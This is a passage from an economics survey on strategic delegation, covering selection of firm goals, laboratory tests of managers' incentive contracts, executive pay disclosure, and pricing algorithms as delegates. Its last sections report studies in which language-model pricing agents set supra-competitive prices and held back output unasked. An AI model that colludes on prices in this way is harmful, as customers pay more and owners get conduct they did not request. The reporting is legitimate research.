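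Suppose many towns have two cafés each, and café owners copy whichever goal earns the most on average across all the towns. When both owners in a town aim at profit, each earns 450. A few restrained owners then appear, each facing a profit maximizer, and earn 452. Their rivals earn 466 but are too few to raise the average for profit maximizers much, so restraint spreads. It keeps spreading once it is common, because a restrained owner's rival earns 469 if also restrained and 466 if aiming at profit.

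Now suppose there is only one town, and the landlord will renew the lease of whichever café earns more. The restrained café earns 14 less than its rival, so it loses its lease. To keep its lease, a café would do better to undercut its rival. By the same calculation as in the quantity example, its lead in profit is greatest at a price of 26.25, whatever the rival charges. If both cafés charged this price, each would earn about 380.

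Survival depends on absolute profit when a firm has to pay its bills from its own earnings, or when owners compare goals across many separate markets. If each café had to earn 451 to cover its rent and its owner's living, two profit maximizers would close, but one restrained owner would be enough to keep both cafés open.

Relative profit matters when firms that harm each other also compete for the same place. A lender may back only one of them, a board may dismiss a manager who falls behind his main competitor, or each firm may use its profit to pay for a fight with the other. Alchian's account includes both absolute and relative standards, since a firm must make a positive profit but does so by being better than its actual competitors.

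The two standards can apply one after the other. Suppose each firm in the quantity example has overheads of 300. Two profit maximizers earn 400 each and survive. If one of them faces a rival with a large, visible sales bonus, it earns 225 and must close, while the rival earns 450. But if each firm sets the sales bonus that is its best reply to the other's, each earns 288 and neither can cover its overheads. An aggressive firm therefore drives out a profit maximizer in this example, but may not survive once other firms become aggressive too.

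### Firms that cannot change course

A firm may also become committed by accident, for example through long contracts with suppliers or managers who are slow to notice change. One might expect competition to replace such a firm with a more flexible one, especially when demand falls.

Suppose both firms in the quantity example produce 20, and the highest price anyone will pay then drops from 100 to 80. If both can adjust, each cuts its output to 13.3 and earns 178. But if the first firm cannot change its output, and the second knows this, the second does best to cut its output to 10. The first then earns 200 and the second earns 100. If each firm has overheads of 120, the flexible firm closes and the inflexible one survives, although two flexible firms would both have survived.

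Inflexibility helps here because, like a sales bonus, it leads the rival to cut output. When demand grows, it leads the rival to raise output instead. If the highest price rises to 120, two flexible firms earn 711 each, but an inflexible firm stays at 20 units and earns 600 while its flexible rival expands to 30 and earns 900. If booms and slumps of this size were equally common, the inflexible firm would average 400 against a flexible rival, less than the 444 it would earn if it could adjust.

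Selection might therefore leave many slow-moving firms in a declining industry. An observer might conclude that the survivors' managers had judged the decline well, when the managers had been unable to react to it. Alchian warned against this inference when he wrote that survivors may seem to have adapted to an environment that has really "adopted them".

### When firms cannot see each other's goals

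The case for profit maximization is strongest when goals are private, because a hidden goal, like a hidden contract, cannot change how rivals behave. According to Güth and Peleg (2001), in *When will payoff maximization survive?*, payoff maximization is evolutionarily stable when goals are common knowledge only if either a player's success does not depend on what others do or his goals do not influence their behavior. These are the two ways the strategic effect can be zero. Güth and Peleg derive similar conditions for private goals.

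*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies players who are matched at random and who always, never or sometimes know each other's preferences. If they never know them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with true payoffs, so players behave as if they maximized those payoffs. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and others had already reached a similar conclusion.

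If players always know each other's preferences, Dekel and colleagues find that a stable outcome must be efficient for the players. Otherwise, a few newcomers who recognized each other could cooperate among themselves, treat everyone else as before, and earn more on average. In a quantity game, efficiency for the firms would mean a monopoly price. Selection can make firms more or less aggressive, depending on which goals are possible. Heifetz and colleagues allow one kind of distortion at a time, and a taste for sales leads to tougher competition. With a richer set of goals, firms can reward each other for holding back, as they could with the rich public contracts discussed earlier.

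Real firms probably know something about each other's goals, but not everything. Heifetz and colleagues extend their overconfidence example to cases where players know each other's type in only some of their encounters. Their formula gives the following results for the quantity example with nearly identical products.

| Share of encounters in which goals are known | Bias, as a bonus per unit | Profit per firm |
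|---|---|---|
| All | 12.0 | 288 |
| Half | 6.3 | 349 |
| One tenth | 1.3 | 391 |
| None | 0 | 400 |

The table shows profits from encounters where the firms know each other's goals. Market selection leads to exact profit maximization only if firms never know each other's goals, but it comes close if they know them only occasionally. The usual assumption that firms maximize profit therefore causes little error in a market where goals are mostly secret.

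Noisy information about other players' types has a different effect from no information. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz and colleagues let each player see the other's type with a random error of limited size. They could not prove a general result, because such games usually have many equilibria, but in their overconfidence example the population again fails to converge to profit maximization. If the initial range of types there is large but limited, the population even converges to the same bias as when players see types perfectly. Signals remain informative because types in this population always vary, whereas Bagwell's noisy observer already knew what the other player would do and so could dismiss a surprising signal as an error.

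Dekel and colleagues find that their conclusions for pure strategies mostly hold when players almost always or almost never know each other's preferences, except that an inefficient equilibrium may become unstable if there is any chance, however small, that players will learn each other's preferences. *A note on evolution of preferences* qualifies this exception by showing that if the signal about preferences is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often players receive the signal. A small chance of full disclosure can therefore matter more than frequent but vague signals.

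Distorted goals may also fail to survive if firms can fake them. A firm that convinced its rival it had a large sales bonus, but secretly aimed at profit, would earn more than one that really had the bonus, just as an owner gains by secretly replacing a contract that his rival believes. Selection would favour such firms until rivals stopped believing anyone. Heifetz and colleagues accept that goals have no effect if firms can announce false ones without penalty. But in their model of costly signals, a player loses more the further his signal is from his true type, and some distortion survives. They draw on the economist Robert Frank's argument that a blush can be a credible sign of character because people cannot easily control it. The equivalent for a firm might be a costly reputation or a workforce it could not easily retrain.

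Even when goals are hidden, selection can favour a firm that gives up some profit to reduce its rival's profit by more. If two firms compete in a single market and only the more profitable one survives, a firm gains an advantage by producing slightly more than the profit-maximizing quantity. The results that favour profit maximizers when goals are private rely on large populations, where harming one rival barely changes the average against which selection compares a firm. Hidden goals therefore support the argument that selection favours profit maximizers only if survival depends on absolute profit or on comparison with a large population.

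### Many firms and free entry

The other standard defense is that so many firms enter that none can influence the others. Güth and Peleg's condition is that a seller's success does not depend on any one competitor's behavior, and they give competitive markets as an example.

The distortion in Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium contracts shrinks as the number of firms grows, but a firm can still earn more by departing slightly from the goal of profit. If ten firms all aim at profit, each earns 29.8, but if one of them visibly gives its manager a bonus of 1 per unit, that firm earns 34.1. This assumes that the other nine notice the bonus and respond to it, which becomes less plausible as the number of firms grows.

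Even with free entry, a market may have room for only a few firms. Suppose each firm in the quantity example has overheads of 100. If all aim at profit, the market has room for five firms, which just cover their overheads at a price of 50. If all reward their managers for sales, it has room for three, which each earn 108 before overheads at a price of 46. A fourth firm that aimed at profit would earn 23 before overheads, and with the best possible sales contract it would earn 36. So if the three incumbents keep their contracts, no profit maximizer can profitably enter and replace them.

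Whether entry restores profit maximization therefore depends on how large overheads are relative to the market. If they are small, the market can support many firms, and each has little to gain from influencing the others. A few firms that all pursue goals other than profit can survive when overheads are large, and newcomers that aim at profit cannot enter.

### The firms that the argument still covers

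The selection argument is strongest for small firms in crowded markets, because they have little influence on each other, their competitors are unlikely to study their goals, and a price close to cost leaves them no money to waste. It is also fairly strong for firms that compete in many separate markets and whose rivals cannot observe their goals, as long as each firm survives on its own earnings.

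A monopolist that faces no threat of entry earns the most by aiming at profit, but competition does little to make it do so. The mine that had the whole market to itself still made a large profit when its manager dug too much. Competitors would not force that manager out, though a takeover or alert shareholders might.

The argument that market selection favours firms that aim at profit is weakest where a few firms know each other well, as in most of the delegation models. But even there, a goal other than profit survives only if it leads rivals to respond in a way that helps the firm, or if it hurts them enough. The quantity-setting firm that committed to a lower output met neither condition, since it lost profit while its rival gained, so its goal would not survive.

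## Evidence from laboratory markets and managers' pay

Strategic delegation works only if owners give their managers goals other than profit and rivals compete less aggressively when they see those goals. Experimenters have tested both conditions in laboratory markets, where managers make no hidden choices about effort and everyone can see the contracts. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in executives' pay, where owners may reward sales for many other reasons.

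### Sales bonuses in the laboratory

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) had 72 students in Berlin play a market game equivalent to the earlier quantity example. Each firm had an owner and a manager, who stayed together for 15 "years". Every year, the owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added the equilibrium bonus of 12 per unit. After seeing both firms' contracts, the managers chose outputs of 16, 20, 24 or 28.

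If managers respond as the theory predicts, an owner who is alone in offering the bonus earns about 448 instead of 400. If the other owner offers it, matching him brings 288 instead of 256. Owners should therefore always choose the bonus, but most did not:

| Version of the experiment | Owners' choices that included the bonus | Output with the bonus, when the rival has none | The rival's output |
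|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100% | 28 | 16 |
| Same rival throughout, four output decisions a year | 17.8% | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| New rival each year, four output decisions a year | 16.1% | 23.9 | 21.5 |
| New rival each year, one output decision a year | 26.7% | 26.3 | 20.6 |

In the two versions with four output decisions a year, owners chose the bonus less often as they gained experience. When they also met a new rival each year, none chose it in the last five years.

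The bonus did not pay because the other firm's manager would not cut his output enough. His firm would have earned the most against an output of 24.3 by producing about 18, but in the version with fixed rivals he produced 23 on average, giving up some of his own salary. The owner who offered the bonus then earned 293 and the other owner earned 272. Two owners who both rewarded profit alone earned roughly 420 each, judging by their firms' average output. The bonus therefore cost an owner about 30 per cent of his profit, though he earned slightly more than his rival. An owner whose survival depended on relative profit might still have wanted it.

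Huck and colleagues think the managers disliked earning less than others and punished the manager with the stronger contract. Cooperation between owners could explain why many began with profit contracts, but cooperation usually declines in such experiments, and here it increased in two of the three versions. They had found similar behavior in an earlier experiment where one firm chose its output first, and some followers produced more when the leader produced more. If rivals respond this way, aggression causes a strategic loss even in quantity competition.

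The experiment tested delegation under narrow conditions. Owners had only two contracts to choose from, and the firms were identical, so any advantage for one of them may have seemed unfair. Huck and colleagues suggest that delegation might do better between firms with different costs, where people would expect some inequality. Unequal contracts also occurred in only 83 of 270 market-years, and each version of the experiment had only three to six independent groups of students.

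### A finer choice of incentives

Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, gave owners more freedom and also tested whether they would choose restraint. Each of their 180 participants in Tilburg played either an owner or a manager. The owner chose a weight between 0 and 2, and the manager's pay was

weight × own owner's payoff + (1 − weight) × the other owner's payoff.

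A weight of 1 makes the manager care only about his own owner's payoff. A higher weight rewards him for hurting the other owner, and a lower one rewards him for helping her. The managers' actions were strategic substitutes in five sessions and strategic complements in the other five. The instructions did not mention firms or prices.

| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
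| Predicted weight | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Average weight chosen | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Owner's payoff in theory if both weights are 1 | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Owner's payoff in theory with the predicted weights | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Owner's average payoff | 64.5 | 44.6 |

With strategic substitutes, the average weight was almost exactly the predicted 1.4. But few owners can have worked out the equilibrium, because their most common choice was 2, the most aggressive weight available. Potters and Yang found no statistically significant difference from 1.4, but this means little because they treat each session as one observation, and with five observations their test cannot reach the usual 5 per cent level.

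With strategic complements, owners should have restrained their managers, but they chose an aggressive weight about 60 per cent of the time. Owners therefore leaned toward aggression in both settings. The only evidence that they adapted to the kind of competition they faced is the difference between the two averages, which was about 0.2 rather than the 0.8 the theory predicts.

Potters and Yang attribute the lack of restraint to the managers' behavior. With strategic complements, managers cooperated more than their contracts encouraged, as participants in price-setting experiments often do even without delegation. An owner whose manager already holds back has less reason to pay him for it. Given how managers actually responded, Potters and Yang calculate that the equilibrium weight was 1.10 with complements and 1.16 with substitutes. Slightly aggressive incentives therefore made sense with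 complements, but the incentives owners chose with substitutes were too aggressive.

Managers in a weak position punished aggressive rivals in this experiment too, but not enough to make aggression clearly unprofitable. This may be why owners chose distorted incentives much more often here than in the Berlin experiment.

In a third experiment, owners chose the type of contract as well as its terms. They could base a manager's pay on profit and revenue, or on their own profit and the rival's. According to *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), owners clearly preferred to pay for performance relative to the rival, as the model behind the experiment predicted. They seem to have done so because these contracts led to better outcomes for both owners, not because choosing them early would commit the owners.

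The managers, however, did not adjust their output to the type of contract or its terms. Owners in this experiment departed from paying on profit alone, as the theory predicts, but a contract that does not change what a manager produces gives his rival no reason to cut output. The paper suggests that fairness matters here as well, since a manager may resent a small share of the profit or a very competitive pay scheme.

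Delegates have been more useful in bargaining. Huck and colleagues describe an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) with a proposer and a responder, as in the earlier bargaining game. Proposers earned significantly more when they used a delegate. Responders may have been less willing to refuse an offer because a refusal would also have hurt the delegate. That advantage would not come from the delegate having a different goal. Potters and Yang mention other experiments in which people used delegates to avoid feeling responsible, or being punished, for an unfair decision.

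### Pay that depends on rivals

Strategic delegation theory predicts that firms competing on price will reward managers partly for their rivals' success. Ordinary agency theory predicts instead that a manager's pay will fall when rivals do well, because profit is a poor measure of his effort when the whole industry prospers.

Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, argued that firms' wish to soften competition could explain why they seldom lowered managers' pay when rivals did well. In their model, the best contract puts a positive weight on rivals' performance, and this weight is larger relative to the weight on the firm's own performance in more competitive industries. They found support for this in American executives' pay. In the working-paper version, Aggarwal and Samwick (1996) also reported that pay depended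 less on performance in more competitive industries, and that other theories of competition and pay did not fit their results.

These results compare different firms and industries, and no outside event changed the firms' reasons for writing contracts. Pay may rise with rivals' profits because a boom lifts the whole industry and boards reward managers for luck. In *Crushing the Competition*, Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025) report that later studies found executives' pay has little connection with competitors' performance and instead follows the industry as a whole.

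The written terms of contracts also fit the softening theory poorly. Bongioanni and colleagues analyzed more than 350,000 executive pay contracts from listed American firms between 2006 and 2021. About a tenth of the performance goals compared the firm with others and rewarded executives for beating them. The number of firms with such contracts rose from under 200 in 2006 to over 550 in 2017. If these firms competed on price, the contracts should in theory have made competition tougher and left the firms' owners worse off.

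Most of these contracts probably have little to do with strategy. In 2021, about 40 per cent of the firms that used relative goals compared themselves only with a stock-market index, such as the S&P 500, which includes many companies outside their markets. Such a comparison helps separate the manager's performance from luck but gives him little reason to attack a particular competitor. Which firms are used for comparison seems to matter, since Strategic Finance's *The effect of relative performance evaluations* reports that companies compete more aggressively the more their comparison groups overlap.

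### Market share in cars and banking

Ritz looked for strategic pay in companies' annual statements to shareholders. In 2004, General Motors and Ford reported that executives' bonuses depended partly on market share, and the investment banks Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch listed market share among the factors that determined pay. In Ritz's model of quantity competition, owners prefer market-share pay to revenue pay because it makes their managers aggressive and also less responsive to what rivals do.

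The terms were public, as the theory requires, and the car companies were competing hard. In June 2005, General Motors' discounts averaged $7,032 per vehicle and Toyota's $4,022. But Ritz calls his evidence selective, and the statements he quotes do not include the weight on market share.

General Motors' statement that management recommended the "very aggressive performance targets" to the board also fits more than one explanation. Ritz takes it as some indication that the company wanted to commit to tough competition, but managers who simply liked running a large company might have recommended the same targets. It is also unclear whether car makers compete on quantity. Ritz suggests that they commit to capacity before they set prices, but two of the three measures in a later study by Matthew Bloomfield classify the car industry as one where firms respond to aggression with aggression. In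 such an industry, owners should penalize sales instead of rewarding market share.

### When American firms had to publish their pay plans

Bloomfield's study comes closest to a field test of strategic delegation because it examines what happened when contracts became visible. In 2006, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required listed companies to explain how they determined top executives' pay, including the performance measures they used. Few firms had published such details before, and those that did often failed to follow their published plans. The new rule made contracts easier to see and also harder to abandon, since a board that departed from its plan had to explain why.

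In *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, Bloomfield (2018) followed 866 firms from 2002 to 2009 and recorded whether any of the chief executive's pay depended on a sales target. If firms reward sales to influence rivals, they should start doing so once rivals can see how they pay their executives. The change should occur only in industries where firms' actions are strategic substitutes, and it should be greatest among firms with large market shares, whose conduct matters most to rivals.

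In those industries, about 10 per cent of firms introduced sales targets in their first year under the rule. The figure was more than 15 per cent for firms with above-median market shares and less than 7 per cent for the rest.

Firms whose financial year ended in December had to comply with the rule in 2006, while most others had until 2007. Among the larger firms in industries with strategic substitutes, the use of sales targets rose by 10 to 13 percentage points more in 2006 at those that already had to comply than at the others, which caught up a year later.

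In industries with strategic complements, the same comparison gave estimates between roughly zero and 4 points, which are too imprecise to rule out a rise of 10 points. Bloomfield's stronger evidence that the two kinds of industry differ comes from another comparison, of firms of all sizes before and after the rule. In that comparison, influential firms shifted more toward sales targets where actions were strategic substitutes, on all three of his measures of competition.

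The measures are a weak point. One uses quarterly accounts to estimate how a firm's gains from expanding change with its rivals' sales. Another uses firms' investment in plant and equipment, and a third uses their spending on research and advertising. Bloomfield argues that the three are unlikely to share the same error because the last two are unrelated to each other. But in his sample, the correlation between the main measure and the one based on plant and equipment is only 0.12, so those two often give different results for which industries are ones where firms should reward managers for sales.

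Bloomfield also checked whether firms behaved as the theory assumes. A firm's production costs were about 5 per cent higher when its chief executive had a sales target, in both kinds of industry and whether or not rivals could see the contract. Before the rule, rivals' sales targets had no clear relation to a firm's production costs. After it, in industries where actions were strategic substitutes, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' published use of sales targets was associated with 2.6 per cent lower production costs. This response was missing in the Berlin laboratory. Bloomfield presents these results as descriptive, because firms choose their own pay plans and may do so for reasons that also affect output.

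### Separating strategy from other motives

Bloomfield grants that firms have good reasons, unrelated to rivals, to reward managers for sales. In *Compensation Disclosures and Strategic Commitment* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021), he describes the standard account, in which pay exists to elicit effort, as remarkably successful at explaining what firms do. Revenue, for example, may measure effort better than profit does if costs fluctuate for reasons the manager cannot control. But these reasons for rewarding sales would not suddenly apply to some firms in 2006 and to others in 2007, depending on when their financial years ended.

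Bloomfield found no similar shift in the use of earnings or cash-flow targets, or in the share of pay at risk, among influential firms in industries with strategic substitutes. If the problem of motivating managers had changed at the same time, firms would probably have altered these other parts of their contracts too.

The rule may still have encouraged boards to use more formal targets because they now had to justify pay in public. Bloomfield's summary statistics imply that, across all firms, sales targets were about 7 percentage points more common once firms came under the rule, and cash-flow targets about 9 points more common. The overall increase in sales targets is therefore poor evidence that boards were acting strategically. But sales targets, unlike cash-flow targets, increased most among the firms that had the most to gain from influencing rivals, which supports the strategic explanation.

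A preference for growth among young firms cannot easily explain this pattern either, because Bloomfield compares each firm with itself over time, and the firms that changed most already had large market shares. But growth may well explain which firms reward sales in general. Judging from his figures, about 24 per cent of observations from industries with strategic substitutes included a sales target, compared with about 40 per cent from industries with strategic complements. The simplest version of the theory predicts the reverse. An earlier study by Simi Kedia (2006), which Potters and Yang describe, did find pay more closely related to sales where actions were strategic substitutes, so comparisons between industries do not settle the question.

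Sales targets became more common after shareholders could read managers' contracts. If managers had obtained these targets because they liked running large firms, we would expect disclosure to make the targets harder to get. This is some evidence against the idea that weak boards explain the increase, though it does not show that boards had approved the older contracts for better reasons.

A harder problem to dismiss is that, before 2006, a firm might have had a sales target without reporting it, so its first report of the target would look like a new contract. Bloomfield excluded reports that were too vague to classify, about 8 per cent of the sample, but this would not catch a clear report that omitted one of several targets. Such omissions could explain his results only if large firms in industries with strategic substitutes were especially likely to omit sales targets and not other measures.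 That seems unlikely, but the data cannot rule it out.

Laboratory experiments remove all these rival explanations, because the owners choose the contracts and everyone sees accurate figures. They also show a motive that the pay studies cannot isolate, which is the desire to beat a competitor whether or not aggression makes him back off. Owners in Potters and Yang's experiment chose aggressive incentives even where theory called for restraint, and some real boards may reward aggression for the same reason.

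### How large the effects are

In the laboratory, the gains from committing were much smaller than predicted or did not appear at all. In the Berlin experiment, an owner who alone offered a sales bonus was predicted to earn 12 per cent more than with a profit contract, but earned about 30 per cent less. When Potters and Yang tested strategic complements, owners could in theory have raised their payoffs by half through mutual restraint, but they achieved almost none of that gain. Losses from the prisoner's dilemma were closer to prediction. With strategic substitutes, owners earned 12 per cent less than they would in theory have earned with neutral incentives, compared with a predicted loss of 9 per cent.

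The pay data show a moderate effect on which contracts firms write. Even after the disclosure rule, most large firms in industries with strategic substitutes did not reward sales. Bloomfield could record only whether a contract had a sales target, because older reports did not reliably give the target's weight. His results therefore cannot show whether the profit weight was near the 0.7 of the two-firm example or only slightly below 1.

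These findings also do not show that owners gained. *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021) reports that the change in pay coincided with higher spending on production and lower profit margins. The models predict this result when several firms reward sales at once, and it suggests that customers benefited more than shareholders.

The only economy-wide estimate here concerns pay based on relative performance. Bongioanni and colleagues put the contracts they collected into a model of quantity competition among listed American firms and compared the result with a world without such pay. In the model, relative performance pay made consumers about 0.1 per cent better off and cut profits by about 0.1 per cent. If firms put more emphasis on relative performance, the total benefit to society would rise from roughly 0.05 to 0.1 per cent.

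These figures come from a simulation that assumes managers do what their contracts reward, but managers in the laboratory did not always do so. The simulated effects are small partly because many contracts compare a firm with companies that are not its competitors, and partly because about a quarter of the firms with relative goals in 2021 named specific competitors but tied less than a fifth of their contracts' value to beating them. Large firms use this kind of pay more often, and in the simulation their tougher competition disproportionately hurts smaller firms that do not use it.

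## Pricing and learning algorithms as delegates

Managers in the laboratory often ignored the incentives their owners had chosen. A pricing program has no sense of fairness to override its instructions, and it applies the same rule every time. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, argue that software commits a firm to its pricing rule, at least in the short run, because the firm revises the program less often than the program changes prices. Between revisions, the firm responds to competitors by a fixed formula, while a human manager could reconsider each price.

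Competitors may be able to infer the formula without seeing the code. Brown and MacKay mention two booksellers on Amazon that sold the same book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of changes raised the prices by about 27 per cent, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million. Anyone who compared the two prices for a few days could have worked out both multipliers.

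Software can also be a weaker commitment than a manager. The code is private, and the owner can replace it at once without anyone's consent, so a competitor who has worked out last week's formula cannot be sure that it still applies. Secretly rewritten contracts pose the same problem, but less severely. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) replies that firms rarely update their pricing rules, and that sellers of pricing software advertise that customers can "set it and forget it". But a firm that leaves its software alone because revising it is a nuisance might still revise it if enough money were at stake.

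### Giving one's own algorithm a false cost

Many programs act thousands of times on a few figures that their users enter. For instance, an advertiser enters how much a customer is worth to him, and the program bids for advertising space. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether users should enter their true figures. They consider *regret-minimizing* programs, which learn from experience until, on average, they do about as well as the best single action would have against the same opponents.

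The figures a user gives such a program affect how it plays, and the other users' programs adapt to that, so accurate figures may not serve the user best. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which two firms compete on quantity, the price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both users report this cost, their programs settle at an output of 1/6 each, and each firm earns 1/36.

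Suppose the first user reports a cost of 3/8 instead. His program raises output to 1/4, the other program learns to cut its output to 1/8, and his true profit rises to 1/32. If both users choose their reports strategically, both report 2/5 and each earns only 1/50.

This is the earlier quantity example in smaller units. The three profits correspond to 400, 450 and 288, and reporting 3/8 corresponds to telling a manager to act on a cost of 25 when the true cost is 40. Reporting a false cost to one's own program is therefore strategic delegation, and the reported cost is the perceived cost from the earlier sections.

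Unlike a manager's contract, the report works even if nobody else sees it, because the other program observes output in each round and cuts its own when the first firm keeps producing a lot.

It can also help with enforcement. In the larger units, once the rival's program has settled at 15, the first user could correct his report and earn up to 506. But the rival's program would then gradually return to 20, leaving the first user with 400 instead of 450. A patient user therefore has reason to leave the false report in place.

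All this requires the rival's program to keep adapting and its user to leave it alone. A rival who chose his own output could refuse to cut back, as many managers did in the Berlin experiment. Kolumbus and Nisan also study the very long run, so their profit figures leave out any losses the firms make while the programs learn.

Software may limit how far a user can understate its costs. The programs in this model do not accept a negative cost, so two firms with no costs both report the truth. In the example of two mines, where digging a unit cost 10, both owners wanted managers who acted as if it cost −8. With these programs, each owner would report zero and earn about 778, more than the 648 each earned with unrestricted contracts.

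Outside quantity competition, Kolumbus and Nisan find that in some games where users' interests are directly opposed, each user gains by misreporting if the other is honest, but when both misreport, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. In related work on auctions, they find that users gain from false reports in the second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and honest bidding is optimal under standard theory. In the first-price auction, where standard theory implies bidding below one's true value, users do best to report their true values to their programs.

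When sellers compete on price, a regret-minimizing program can result in high prices even if it never punishes a competitor. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a seller whose competitor uses such a program. Many of the seller's possible strategies, including some that ignore what the program does, result in prices close to the monopoly level. An owner who installs a program that only adapts therefore gives his competitor the chance to act as leader.

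### Objectives written in words

An owner who delegates to a language model sets its objective by writing instructions, and small changes in wording can affect the prices it sets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices under two versions of the instructions. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher under one than the other, including when one firm's product was better than its rival's. The wording therefore has a similar function to the profit weight in a manager's contract, except that the owner cannot calculate its effect in advance.

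A delegate told to pursue profit may also show restraint that its owner did not ask for. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models choose output and investment for competing firms. The models chose well against programs that always played the equilibrium or always made the best reply to recent play. Against each other, they produced less than the equilibrium quantity and earned more. The paper's main text reports prices as high as 200 per cent of the competitive level, but its abstract says 200 per cent above it.

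This complicates the case for rewarding sales. If both delegates are already holding back, a sales target might end their restraint and leave both owners worse off. Deshpande and Jacobson's experiments do not settle this, because they varied the opponents and the mix of firms rather than the models' objectives. They did find that making the few largest firms use best-reply programs brought prices back to the competitive level, but this is a commitment that a regulator would impose to benefit customers.

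### How fast an algorithm should learn

Instead of changing his algorithm's objective, an owner may choose how quickly it learns. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms that sell the same product at either a high price or a low one. In its example, both firms earn 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low price. If they charge different prices, the cheaper firm earns 9 and the other −3. Each firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

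Each algorithm starts with some probability of charging the high price and reduces it in proportion to what the firm would gain from the low price. That gain is 1 against a rival charging the high price (9 instead of 8) and 2 against a rival charging the low price (−1 instead of −3). If the rival charges the high price with probability y, the average gain is 2 − y, and the first firm's own probability, x, falls at the rate

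speed × (2 − y) / 2.

The rival's probability falls in the same way, with x in place of y. Both probabilities reach zero and stay there whatever speeds the owners choose, so the market always ends at the competitive price. The owners' choices affect only the path to that price. Each owner chooses a speed at the start to maximize his profit over the whole period, with later profit counting for less.

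Although the low price is always more profitable, an owner may not want the fastest algorithm available. A faster algorithm has a positive direct effect, because the firm undercuts its rival sooner. But it also has a negative strategic effect, because as x falls, the rival's gain from the low price rises from 1 towards 2, and the rival's algorithm cuts its price sooner as well. The prices are strategic complements, as at the two cafés.

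Suppose both probabilities start at 0.9 and the owners discount future profit at a rate of 1. If the rival's speed is 1, the first owner's best reply is a speed of about 0.91. The two speeds are best replies to each other when both are about 0.48. At those speeds, both firms reach the low price after about 2.5 units of time, compared with 1.2 if both speeds are 1.

The paper's equations also give the owners' profits. The table shows each firm's average profit over time, with later profit discounted. If both firms charged the low price from the start, each would average −1.

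| First firm's speed | Rival's speed | First firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.517 | 2.517 |
| 0.908 | 1 | 2.518 | 2.740 |
| 0.479 | 0.479 | 4.285 | 4.285 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 4.244 | 2.464 |

If only one owner slows his algorithm, he gains almost nothing and his rival gains about 0.22. In the café example, too, one café's restraint mostly benefited the other. But if both owners slow their algorithms to the equilibrium speed, each gains about 1.77.

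The last row shows that this could be fragile, because an owner who returned to a speed of 1 would lose only 0.04, while his rival would lose 1.82. If the owners cared about relative profit, whether because only one firm could survive or because they liked to win, each would have a strong reason to speed up.

The result reverses if the firms' choices are strategic substitutes. Suppose a firm that undercuts a high-priced rival now earns 11, not 9. The gain from the low price is then 3 against a high-priced rival and 2 against a low-priced one. When the first firm's algorithm cuts its price, the rival gains less by following, so its algorithm slows down and the first firm has longer to undercut it. Both effects favor speed, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that in this case each owner always wants a faster algorithm, so no pair of speeds is an equilibrium. If there is a maximum speed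 that is technically possible, both owners choose it.

Strategic complements do not guarantee an equilibrium at moderate speeds. The proof covers only certain starting points, and it requires that a firm that undercuts its rival lose enough when the rival also switches to the low price. In the example, that loss is 10, five times the gain from matching a low price. Where the equilibrium exists, its speed is proportional to the discount rate. If the owners' discount rate were half as high, they would choose speeds of about 0.24, and the high prices would last twice as long.

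The effect of weaker complementarity depends on how much a firm loses when its rival switches. If the loss is large, owners keep speeds low mainly to avoid provoking a faster response, so they choose higher speeds when rivals respond less. If the loss is smaller, they keep speeds low mainly to prolong the high prices. In that case, a weaker response means a firm's own high price does less to slow its rival, so owners choose even lower speeds to compensate.

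As with a false cost, the rival does not need to see the setting, because his algorithm responds to prices. But the owner has to keep the setting fixed. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues report that near a stable equilibrium firms always prefer to learn faster, which suggests that both owners would want to raise their algorithms' learning speeds as prices approached the competitive level. They cannot do so in the model, because each owner chooses a speed only once.

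The model has only two firms and two prices, and it takes the high starting prices as given. There is no evidence yet that firms choose slow algorithms for this reason. If they did, customers would pay high prices for longer, since that is the only way the owners gain. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore warn competition authorities against approving an algorithm just because it eventually reaches the competitive price.

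### Firms that change prices at different intervals

Speed can also mean how often a firm can change its price. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two could change prices within an hour, one did so once a day, and two did so once a week, early on Sunday morning. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the two fastest retailers changed their prices for it 13 and 34 per cent more often than usual over the next three days.

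A slow retailer is committed to its price until the next update, and a fast one can respond in the meantime. If a café could change its prices only once a week and its rival could do so at any time, the slow café would be in the same position as the owner who wrote a public contract for restraint, but without needing a contract. It would earn 452 and the fast café 466, instead of 450 each.

Each café would rather be the fast one, but both are better off when their speeds differ. Brown and MacKay find that firms therefore choose different frequencies when they can decide how often to change prices. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that a firm may keep its pricing slow to protect its profit, even though a faster rival earns more.

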